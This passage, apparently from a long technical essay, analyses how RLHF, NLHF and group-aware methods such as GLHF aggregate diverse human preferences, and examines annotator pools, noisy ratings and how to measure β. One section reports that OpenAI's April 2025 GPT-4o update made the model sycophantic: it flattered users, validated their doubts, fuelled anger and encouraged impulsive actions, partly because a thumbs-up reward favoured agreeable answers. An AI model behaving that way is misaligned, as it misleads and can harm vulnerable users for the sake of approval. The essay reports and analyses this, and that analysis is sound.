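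This version brought the policies closer to their reward models. The gap, measured as a KL divergence on pairs of sampled responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the retrained Llama model's answers were more than twice as long as under ordinary RLHF and had lower entropy, the measure of variety that the penalty was meant to raise. The experiment didn't test whether any group of people was better off.

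Matching has the same problem with paraphrases as the Borda score. If the model can word the chicken recipe in two ways with the same reward, the probability of lentils falls from 30.4% to 17.9%. The penalty reproduces the split between individual texts, which equals the split between opinions only if every opinion has the same number of wordings.

A result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* helps locate the cause of collapse. Suppose utilities are linear in known features and users ask the same questions as annotators did. If a model picks between two answers with the probabilities its fitted reward implies, everyone's average utility is the same as if the model had followed the choice of a randomly picked annotator on each question. So pooling annotators' choices still leaves a minority some influence. RLHF can remove this influence in the next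 step, when it turns the reward into a policy.

### Aims other than the average

A developer who has to give everyone the same policy can aim for something other than the highest average. For the two recipes, the options look like this:

| Aim | How often the model suggests chicken | Meat eaters' utility | Vegetarians' utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
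| Shares in proportion to group size | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Each user's group decides | varies by user | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Helping the vegetarians lowers the average a lot here because there is no compromise recipe. If a third recipe were worth 0.6 to everybody, always suggesting it would lower the average by only 0.1. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours such compromises, so RLHF may sometimes treat a minority better than a policy that maximises average utility would.

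#### The worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It identifies types of annotator in the data and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever type it serves worst. If the estimated rewards are right, no other allowed policy gives its worst-served type a higher reward.

The main objection to the max-min policy is that a hard-to-please group can determine the result for everyone. Suppose one answer is worth 0.30 to both groups, and another is worth 0.25 to the first group and 1 to the second. The max-min policy always gives the first answer, which leaves the first group 0.05 better off and the second 0.70 worse off than under the other answer. The developer also needs to know which group is worst off, and comparisons alone can't show that.

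A related method, group robust preference optimisation, does not use utilities. It minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best result. In an extreme case, the members of one group split evenly on every pair, so that group's loss can't fall below log 2. Before training, the model's loss is exactly log 2 for every group, so the model already minimises the largest loss, even if another group's members agree on everything and would benefit greatly from training.

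#### Shares in proportion

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2026), Kim and colleagues aim for a single policy that represents groups with different favourites in proportion to their size. They also limit how much anyone can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Even anonymous comparisons provide some information about group sizes. If people choose without error, everyone whose favourite is a given response picks it over any other, so the share of people in that group can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. If 70% of users prefer chicken to lentils, at most 30% can have lentils as their favourite.

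But proportional shares don't reflect how much people have at stake. In the earlier example, 30% of users value x at 1 and the other 70% slightly prefer y. A proportional policy gives x only 30% of the time, so the average utility is 0.19. This is better than the 0.14 from always giving y but well below the 0.30 from always giving x. The policy's answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so most of the minority still get y.

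#### A set of rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with several. For each pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. The method doesn't need predefined groups or a record of who made each choice.

These rewards keep disagreement visible, but they don't determine which answer a given user should get, and they may not show whether the same people always lose. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on each of two questions. Ten rewards can match both splits whether the same three take the minority side both times or three others take it on the second question. If a policy follows the majority on both questions, 30% of people get neither of their preferred answers in the first case, while everyone gets at least one in the second. Comparisons that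 can't be linked to a person fit both cases equally well.

### Learning one policy for many groups

Chatbots with user accounts often have information about the user from custom instructions, settings or remembered conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use such information in a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). The developer names the groups before training, and the model must be given each user's group membership during both training and use.

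If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately in each one. Overlap makes this harder, because someone who is both over 45 and a coffee expert belongs to two groups but can get only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each, because 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations.

GLHF instead keeps a "specialist" policy and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the specialists of all the groups to which that user belongs, giving more influence to specialists with higher weights. In the version that performs best, the user compares a response drawn from this mixture with a random other one. If the mixture gives the winner probability π(w) and the loser π(l), the scores are

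winner: +π(l) / (π(w) + π(l))

loser: −π(w) / (π(w) + π(l))

Suppose the mixture for a vegetarian suggests chicken 80% of the time and lentils 20%. If the user picks lentils, lentils score +0.8 and chicken scores −0.2. If the user picks chicken, as the mixture predicted, chicken scores only +0.2 and lentils score −0.8. All other responses score zero in both cases.

The algorithm then updates the specialist of every group that includes this user. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × score), where η is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities and, if necessary, moves the result back inside the KL limit. It also raises the weight of any specialist whose average score is positive. In the example, a specialist that suggests lentils 60% of the time has an average score of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it gains weight.

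After the last comparison, each user's final policy is the average of the mixtures the algorithm would have used for that user at every step. To produce an answer, the developer can pick a saved step at random and use that step's mixture for the user.

#### Why every group is protected

The mixture's own average score is always zero (here, 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2), so one specialist can gain weight only if others lose it. With K groups, each weight starts at 1/K, and the total stays at 1 apart from a small correction for changing step sizes. If a group's specialist kept beating the mixture among the group's members, its weight would grow to roughly exp(αG)/K, where G is its total score and α is the step size for the weights. But no weight can exceed the total, so G can't be much larger than log(K)/α. Each specialist also learns to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy for its group. GLHF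 therefore produces a policy that no allowed fixed policy can beat by much in any group.

For a group that makes up a share pₖ of users, let the margin be the share of comparisons that a rival policy wins minus the share that it loses. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no allowed fixed policy has a margin in group k above

8√z + 8z, where z = (m − 1)H / (T pₖ)

Here m is the number of responses and T is the number of users, who make one comparison each. H is the KL limit τ plus terms that grow only logarithmically with K and the required confidence, and extremely slowly with T. A group with 1% of the users therefore needs 100 times as many comparisons as the whole population for the same margin. The number of groups matters much less, since going from 10 groups to 1,000 of the same size roughly doubles the comparisons needed.

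The linearisation lemma then applies within each group. As the margin shrinks to zero, GLHF's distortion in every group falls to at most S/s, or 2.34 at β = 4.6. NLHF guarantees the same factor for the population as a whole, but here the result for each group is compared with the best single policy for that group. The factor is the best possible if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences.

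#### Groups whose members agree

The guarantee improves when group members want similar things, because the earlier bound on shortfalls from people's favourite responses also applies within each group. If R is the average shortfall under the group's best single policy, GLHF with enough data guarantees the group at least

A(best policy for the group) − (S/s − 1) × R

Suppose the best single policy averages 0.80 for a group and personal favourites would average 0.85. At β = 4.6, GLHF guarantees at least 0.80 − 1.34 × 0.05 = 0.73, compared with 0.34 from the general factor. In the recipe example, R is zero for both groups if the KL limit lets the policy always give each group its favourite. A developer who knows which users are vegetarian can then expect GLHF to suggest lentils to them and chicken to everyone else.

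A tight KL limit can also make R large, because a group whose shared favourite is rare under the reference policy still can't get it often. The gain from naming groups therefore depends on choosing groups that predict preferences and on a reference policy that can already produce what those groups want.

The guarantee covers only the groups that the developer names. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user who all want the same response. The named groups are kinds 1 and 2, and kinds 2 and 3. A policy that serves only kind 2 gives each group an average of 1/2 but the population only 1/3, because kind 2 counts towards both groups. Naming the whole population as a group solves this. People who belong to two groups can also be overlooked. A policy that serves only kinds 1 and 3 still gives each group an average of 1/2, but gives kind 2 nothing. A developer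 can protect such an overlap by naming it as a group.

### Four coffees and a blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF in the same coffee study as NLHF. They rescaled people's ratings from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 1 scale and treated them as utilities. The main analysis had 3,369 respondents and six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The simulated users always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and all policies had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from an equal mixture of the four coffees.

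The researchers divided the utility of each group's best allowed policy by what the group actually got, and then took the worst group in each run:

| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Untrained equal mixture | 1.12 | 1.74 |

NLHF did almost perfectly for the coffee drinkers as a whole, with a distortion of 1.005. But its worst-served group got only about 78% of what the best single policy for that group would have provided, compared with 93% under GLHF and 89% without any training.

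Training on the whole population's choices made several groups worse off, probably because women, people aged 45 or over and people with less expertise tended to have the opposite preferences to the population as a whole. Each of these groups made up between 14% and 24% of respondents, so the majority's choices moved the policy towards coffees they disliked, whereas the equal mixture gave them their favourites some of the time. Loosening the KL limit on training improved NLHF's result for the whole population but worsened its results for these three groups.

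The last column of the table comes from six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated the answers while role-playing as people of different ages, education, technical backgrounds and tastes in writing. The researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The untrained mixture was the worst option here because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time, so learning which answers were wrong helped everyone.

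Worst-group distortion in the coffee study also stayed low when choices were noisy (β = 4), at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. These results are far better than can be guaranteed in theory for so few people. With 95% confidence, the formula for the largest margin gives 2.5 for the group aged 45 or over, although no margin can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1, at which no fixed policy could win more than 55% of comparisons in this group, would take about 1.35 million comparisons for a single prompt with only four responses.

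But the studies favour GLHF more than a real chatbot would. The researchers deliberately included groups that disagreed with the majority, and had already explored the coffee data when they chose them. They also assume that a one-point difference in rating means the same to everyone and that the lowest rating is worth nothing. The studies don't compare GLHF with RLHF or DPO, or with other methods that use group membership. RLHF also gives everyone one policy, so it would face the same conflict between the majority and these groups, but the studies don't show how large its losses would be.

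### What tailoring costs

The most obvious drawback is reduced privacy. GLHF requires data on which groups people belong to, though not their names, and groups that predict preferences well may be based on age, health or religion. A minority also has to supply many comparisons before the guarantee is of much use to its members, so people in the smallest groups would each have to disclose the most.

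Developers could still let users keep such facts to themselves. In the coffee study, people who didn't report a characteristic stayed in the group that contained everyone but not in the groups defined by that characteristic. The guarantee for everyone is only an average, so it doesn't protect people who withhold information if their tastes differ from other people's. A developer could also treat those who "did not say" as a group.

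Group labels can also be wrong, and the effect depends on when the errors occur. Suppose 20% of the labels in the recipe example are wrong, both in training and in use. Most people labelled vegetarian are still vegetarians, so the model suggests lentils to them and chicken to everyone else. Average utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The vegetarians' average rises from 0 to 0.8, but the meat eaters' falls from 1 to 0.8 because one in five of them now gets lentils.

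Once more than 30% of labels are wrong, most of the people labelled vegetarian eat meat. The model then learns to suggest chicken to everyone, so tailoring has no effect. Errors that appear only after training are more dangerous. If labels were accurate in training but 40% are wrong in use, perhaps because families share accounts, average utility drops to 0.6, which is worse than without tailoring. The same risk arises when an algorithm infers people's types from their choices.

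Tailoring can also mislead users. If one group had preferred a false explanation of why the sky is blue, GLHF would have learnt to give it to them. Utility here includes only what an answer is worth to the person who asked, so it leaves out how the model's advice affects the neighbour who plays loud music.

### When one answer has to serve everybody

Sometimes tailoring is impossible because a decision affects many people at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies such decisions, including who should receive a donated kidney and where a charity should send food. It proposes maximising average utility while guaranteeing each person a minimum, or floor. If the floor is what each person would get from a model that chose between the options at random, nobody ends up worse off than that. Setting the same floor for everyone and raising it as high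 as possible gives the max-min solution.

The optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The developer can therefore set the floor to compromise between maximising average utility and maximising the utility of the worst-off person.

Floors apply to a person's average over all questions, so they restrict the model less than a floor on each question would. If the recipe question were the only one, a floor at the random level would force the model to suggest each recipe half the time. But suppose there are two equally common questions. On the first, 70% of users prefer the first answer by 0.8 and the rest prefer the second by 0.2. On the second, the same 70% prefer the first answer by 0.1 and the rest prefer the second by 0.6. The model achieves the highest average by giving the majority's answer to the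 first question and the minority's answer to the second. Each group gets its preferred answer on the question it cares about more, so both do better than under random choice.

The researchers used real choices between language-model responses by 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. They estimated each annotator's preferences from that person's own choices, using 15 features of the responses, and calculated how much utility different policies would give each annotator. Three policies each left some annotators worse off than random choice: maximising average utility, following one pooled reward (as in RLHF), and following the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator. The RLHF calculation left out the reference policy and the KL penalty, so preference collapse could make the losses larger.

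Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average utility, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from the small number of people whose floors were binding. Some of them may have truly unusual needs, and those are the people a floor should protect. For others, the 15 features may describe their preferences badly, in which case everyone else gives up utility to protect them from a loss they wouldn't actually suffer.

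In the Community Alignment data and in trolley problems, where a driverless car has to hit one group of people or another, annotators often disagreed about which option was better. In the kidney and food choices, they mostly agreed on which option was better and differed in how strongly they preferred it, so a policy that was good on average left fewer people worse off.

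## Whose choices are collected and what they reveal

Every guarantee discussed so far assumes that annotators are a random sample of users and that they choose between responses according to the utility they would get from each. The first assumption was false for the best-documented pool of annotators, and the second is more plausible for some kinds of questions than for others.

### Who supplies the feedback

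To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers screened applicants partly on how well they recognised sensitive prompts and partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. The contractors were therefore not a random sample of any population, and even after this screening, pairs of them agreed only about 73% of the time.

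Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences their model was aligned to. Contractors made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

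"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether the results depended on particular contractors. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training data. The contractors' preferences were therefore similar, which eases the concern about overfitting but provides little evidence about what users prefer.

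The instructions create a second gap between theory and practice. The contractors had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, whereas the theory describes people who choose what they want for themselves. Inferring others' wants could help. In the earlier example, x is worth 0.16 more than y to the average user but wins only 49.6% of comparisons. If every annotator knew the average utilities and chose by them, x would win 68% at β = 4.6, and RLHF would favour the better response. But annotators would have to know how much an answer matters to strangers. Someone who never needed a Pell Grant may not realise how much information about the grants is worth to a student who needs one.

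*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba have published about how they align their models. In its early work, Anthropic mainly hired US-based crowdworkers and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It discarded comparisons in which the annotator reported the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

That seemingly routine filter can reverse a result. Suppose the 70% who slightly prefer y all report the weakest preference. The filter drops their choices, leaving only the minority's, and x wins 99% of the remaining comparisons. Average utility rises here because the people removed had little at stake. It would fall if people with a lot at stake understated their preferences.

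Later documents are less informative about annotators. In a survey that runs to September 2025, Chalkidis found no further details about OpenAI's annotators in the documents for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside companies manage the workers who select preferred outputs. Google's first Gemini report says that gender, age and ethnicity were considered for some data projects, but not whether these included preference data. In a lecture that cites figures from 2026, Lambert still calls the collection and processing of such data the most opaque part of the training that follows the initial text stage. Contracts with data suppliers often restrict what a developer can release, and outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

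Developers have disclosed more about the kinds of feedback they use. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. Anthropic also uses written principles. According to Chalkidis, its constitution for Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a model uses the principles to generate training data. Distortion results apply to these sources to very different degrees:

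| Source of feedback | Do the distortion results apply? |
|---|---|
| Paid annotators compare responses | Yes, if they resemble users and choose by their own utility |
| Users compare two responses in the product | Yes, for the users who answer |
| Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No, because the user judges one response and decides whether to react at all |
| An AI model compares responses using written principles | Only if its choices match users' win rates |
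| A developer adds several reward signals together | No, because the proofs cover a reward fitted to choices alone |

An AI judge with one set of principles acts much like a single annotator. Its choices may rarely conflict, so a reward can fit them almost perfectly, but that fit measures how closely the reward follows the principles. Whether users benefit depends on who wrote the principles and how well the judge applies them. Current products combine several of these sources, so the theorems describe one part of their training.

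### How much people differ

People often want different answers from a model, which is why an unrepresentative pool can do harm. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and the researchers set quotas elsewhere to balance the regions of the world.

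Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset links these scores to a profile of each participant, which preference data usually lacks.

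The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well on controversial subjects but poorly in conversations without a set theme, and another did the reverse.

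Their third case study comes closest to addressing who should supply feedback. The researchers repeatedly drew a random group of participants and chose the model that group rated highest on average as the one model for everybody. They then measured how well that model suited the wider population, using its average rating and how often people rated it highest in the opening turn.

In the US sample, smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for non-white participants. These groups chose by average rating rather than by votes on pairs, so the losses come from who was asked, not from under-counting strong preferences.

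No model suited everybody. The model that US participants rated top most often came top only 45% of the time when they saw it with up to three others. Picking at random from four would give 25%, so this is a real lead, but most people preferred another model. The participants were also more alike than the world's users, since they all spoke English and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. But the researchers had deliberately steered conversations towards disagreement, so everyday requests may divide people less.

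Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to express two opposing values and a balance between them.

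They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. The second contrasts self-expression with survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. In all five countries, people's average position was near the middle, but many people on each side had clear preferences.

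Researchers including Santurkar and colleagues had been studying political and cultural bias in language models since 2023. Zhang and colleagues measured it in 21 newer models by giving them the same prompts and having GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, all 21 leaned towards both secular and self-expression values. The researchers counted people as within the models' range if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, and only 41% did.

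The 41% figure measures coverage, not utility. Someone just outside the boundary counts as unrepresented but may be happy with the answers. The analysis also left out cases where people chose the default Llama answer, which removes some of the evidence that people like what models already produce. Because the researchers tested finished models, the result doesn't separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of the original training text. Even so, the models are strikingly uniform given how much their human judges differed.

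Similar candidate answers also make disagreement harder to learn. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A religious annotator would usually have had nothing suitable to choose, so recruiting more religious annotators would have achieved little. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. With an AI judge standing in for people with particular values, models fine-tuned on the varied answers beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time, compared with close to half the time for models trained on ordinary samples.

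The researchers then used this method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

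The last two rows matter most for the theory, because ten people's judgments of the same prompt show how a population splits, and 67 answers from one person help to show what that person wants. Annotators explained their choice in their own words for 44% of comparisons. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

The design makes the data less suitable for ordinary RLHF in two ways. The answers in a set are deliberately varied, so they are not the independent draws that the Borda result needs. Annotators also pick only one answer out of four. If a developer converts these choices into pairs, a person who picked the third answer is not counted in the comparison between the first and second, so the win rate for that pair does not average over everyone. InstructGPT's contractors avoided this second problem by ranking all the answers they saw.

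### When a skewed pool changes the answer

A short calculation shows how large a skew has to be before it matters. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and two possible replies, one that draws on faith and one that is secular. Suppose that half the users are religious, and give the replies these invented utilities:

| | Spiritual reply | Secular reply | How often they pick the spiritual reply at β = 4.6 |
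|---|---|---|---|
| Religious users | 0.9 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Other users | 0.4 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 54% |

The spiritual reply is better on average, and a representative pool would choose it. If a share t of annotators is religious, its win rate is

0.94t + 0.14(1 − t)

which falls below one half when t is less than 45%. With 35% religious annotators, the spiritual reply wins only 42% of comparisons, and RLHF, DPO and NLHF all favour the secular one. In general, if one group picks a response with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, the preferred response changes at t = (1/2 − q)/(p − q), provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

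A small pool of annotators can misrepresent users even when recruitment is unbiased. If a developer drew 40 annotators at random from these users, there would be a 32% chance of getting too few religious people for the spiritual reply to win. With 115 annotators, as in HH-RLHF, the chance is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Even unlimited comparisons from the same annotators would not lower these chances, because the error comes from who is in the pool.

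A developer who knows each annotator's group can correct the skew by weighting. If 35% of annotators but half of users are religious, each religious annotator's choices should count 0.5/0.35 = 1.43 times and everyone else's 0.77 times, which restores the correct win rate of 54%. But if only two of 40 annotators were religious, those two people's choices would carry half the total weight. Weighting also assumes that religious annotators want what religious users want, though people who do paid labelling may be unusual members of any group.

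We can add this kind of skew to the earlier guarantees. Let R be the largest factor by which any group's share of users exceeds its share of annotators, and R′ the largest factor in the opposite direction. If annotators otherwise resemble the users in their group, then for any policy

average utility to users ≤ R × average utility to annotators

average utility to annotators ≤ R′ × average utility to users

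Applying the first line to the best allowed policy and the second to the trained one multiplies the guarantee by R × R′. With 35% religious annotators, R is 1.43 and R′ is 1.3, so NLHF's guaranteed factor at β = 4.6 rises from 2.34 to about 4.35. With 5% religious annotators, it rises to about 45. If a group is missing from the pool, there is no guarantee. These are worst cases, and in the example the wrong reply leaves users only 0.10 worse off on average. But the worst-case factor can grow without limit as annotators differ more from users, so recruitment matters at least as much as the choice between RLHF and NLHF.

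### When an answer is not a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check that annotators have preferences before asking how to combine them. They think developers have skipped this check. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later research showed that people also construct preferences on the spot, so wording and order affect what they choose.

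The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to answer. A constructed preference depends on which consideration happens to come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty task or careless reading. A genuine preference is reasonably stable and predicts other choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have genuine preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about politics, harm and emotional support, where people also disagree most.

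The same person sometimes gives very different ratings to identical or equivalent text. One PRISM participant saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, though 70.8% differed by no more than 15.

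The PRISM statistics are less convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same participant had rated two very similar items. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of these cases, although the median participant's rate was 56%. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the cases, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. Even if the differences in the other 80% were all almost 15 points, those in the inconsistent 20% would have to average nearly 60. The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and called 25 of them non-attitudes. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, this doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

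How much damage such answers do depends on whether they are random. Suppose a share c of annotators toss a coin. A response with a true win rate of p then has an observed rate of

(1 − c)p + c/2

Annotators who choose at random move every win rate, and so every Borda score, the same fraction of the way towards one half, which leaves the ranking intact. If 30% of annotators do this, a response that should win 70% of comparisons wins 64%, and its lead in fitted reward shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58. The developer needs about twice as many comparisons to detect that lead, but the model still learns to prefer the right response.

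Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose some annotators always pick the longer of two responses, and the rest prefer the shorter one 60% of the time. The longer response wins overall if more than one annotator in six always picks it, and collecting more data only makes the developer more confident in the mistake. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of such habits. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers, lists and answers ending in a question, although the features tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Some people may also really prefer longer answers, and choices alone don't show whether someone picked an answer out of habit or because they preferred it.

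Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms is systematic too. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

This effect is large, but the filtered answers aren't necessarily closer to people's values. Many PluriHarms prompts are dangerous requests, and an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who judges case by case and uses the whole scale. Filtering for consistency could therefore also skew the pool, by removing people with more lenient views as well as people without views. The 18.6% isn't an error rate for RLHF either, because the annotators rated how harmful a prompt is, not which of two responses is better. The researchers leave open whether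 filtering produces better reward models.

Consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators understand the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in preferences, though clearer instructions might remove it. In its early work, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret the word for themselves, which captured more variety but left it unclear what that variety consisted of.

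### The GPT-4o update

A developer could avoid unrepresentative annotators by learning from users directly. OpenAI tried a version of this in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. By OpenAI's own account, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

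The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. As a hypothetical example, if the primary reward favours a candid answer by 0.5 and the thumbs signal favours a flattering one by 1, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the total weight.

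OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the signals from users were positive. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

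In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

This is an imperfect test of learning from users because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and a thumbs-up differs from a pairwise comparison. But comparisons made on the spot can have the same weakness, since a person who enjoys flattery may well pick the flattering answer. A representative sample wouldn't help if most users do this.

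Whether the update lowered average utility depends on what utility means. If it means how much people like an answer when they read it, the A/B test suggests that utility may have gone up. OpenAI judged the model by a different standard, based partly on its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. I find that judgement easy to defend for users in distress, but it came from the developer's view of what is good for users, not from their ratings. We can't use distortion to choose between the two standards, because it takes each user's utility as given.

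### What it would take to measure β

Most of the numerical guarantees use an assumed value, β = 4.6. Agreement between annotators isn't enough by itself to check that value.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair of responses had the same win rate p. Two annotators would then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p would be about 84%. If everyone had identical utilities, β times the typical utility gap between responses would be log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. β would then be about 4.6 if the typical gap is 0.36, but about 17 if it is 0.1. Alternatively, every contractor might choose with perfect reliability and the group might split 84–16, in which case β would be enormous.

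Asking the same people again would help separate these explanations, as in the example with x and y, but the researcher would still need a scale for the gaps in utility. Since each user's utilities run from 0 to 1, the most direct method is to find responses near the two ends of a user's scale and see how often that user picks the worse one. That rate could differ between questions about recipes and questions about abortion, so a single β for a whole assistant may not mean much.

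Measuring the actual loss of a deployed assistant is harder still, because the best achievable policy may give answers that nobody has yet rated. Ratings of several models on the same prompts could provide a lower bound on that loss. If users rate a rival's answers 10% higher on average, and the developer could have trained its own model to give them, then the best achievable policy would give users at least 1.1 times the utility they get now. This assumes that ratings measure utility and that the bottom of the slider means an answer is worth nothing, and the same uncertainty about the zero point affects distortion.
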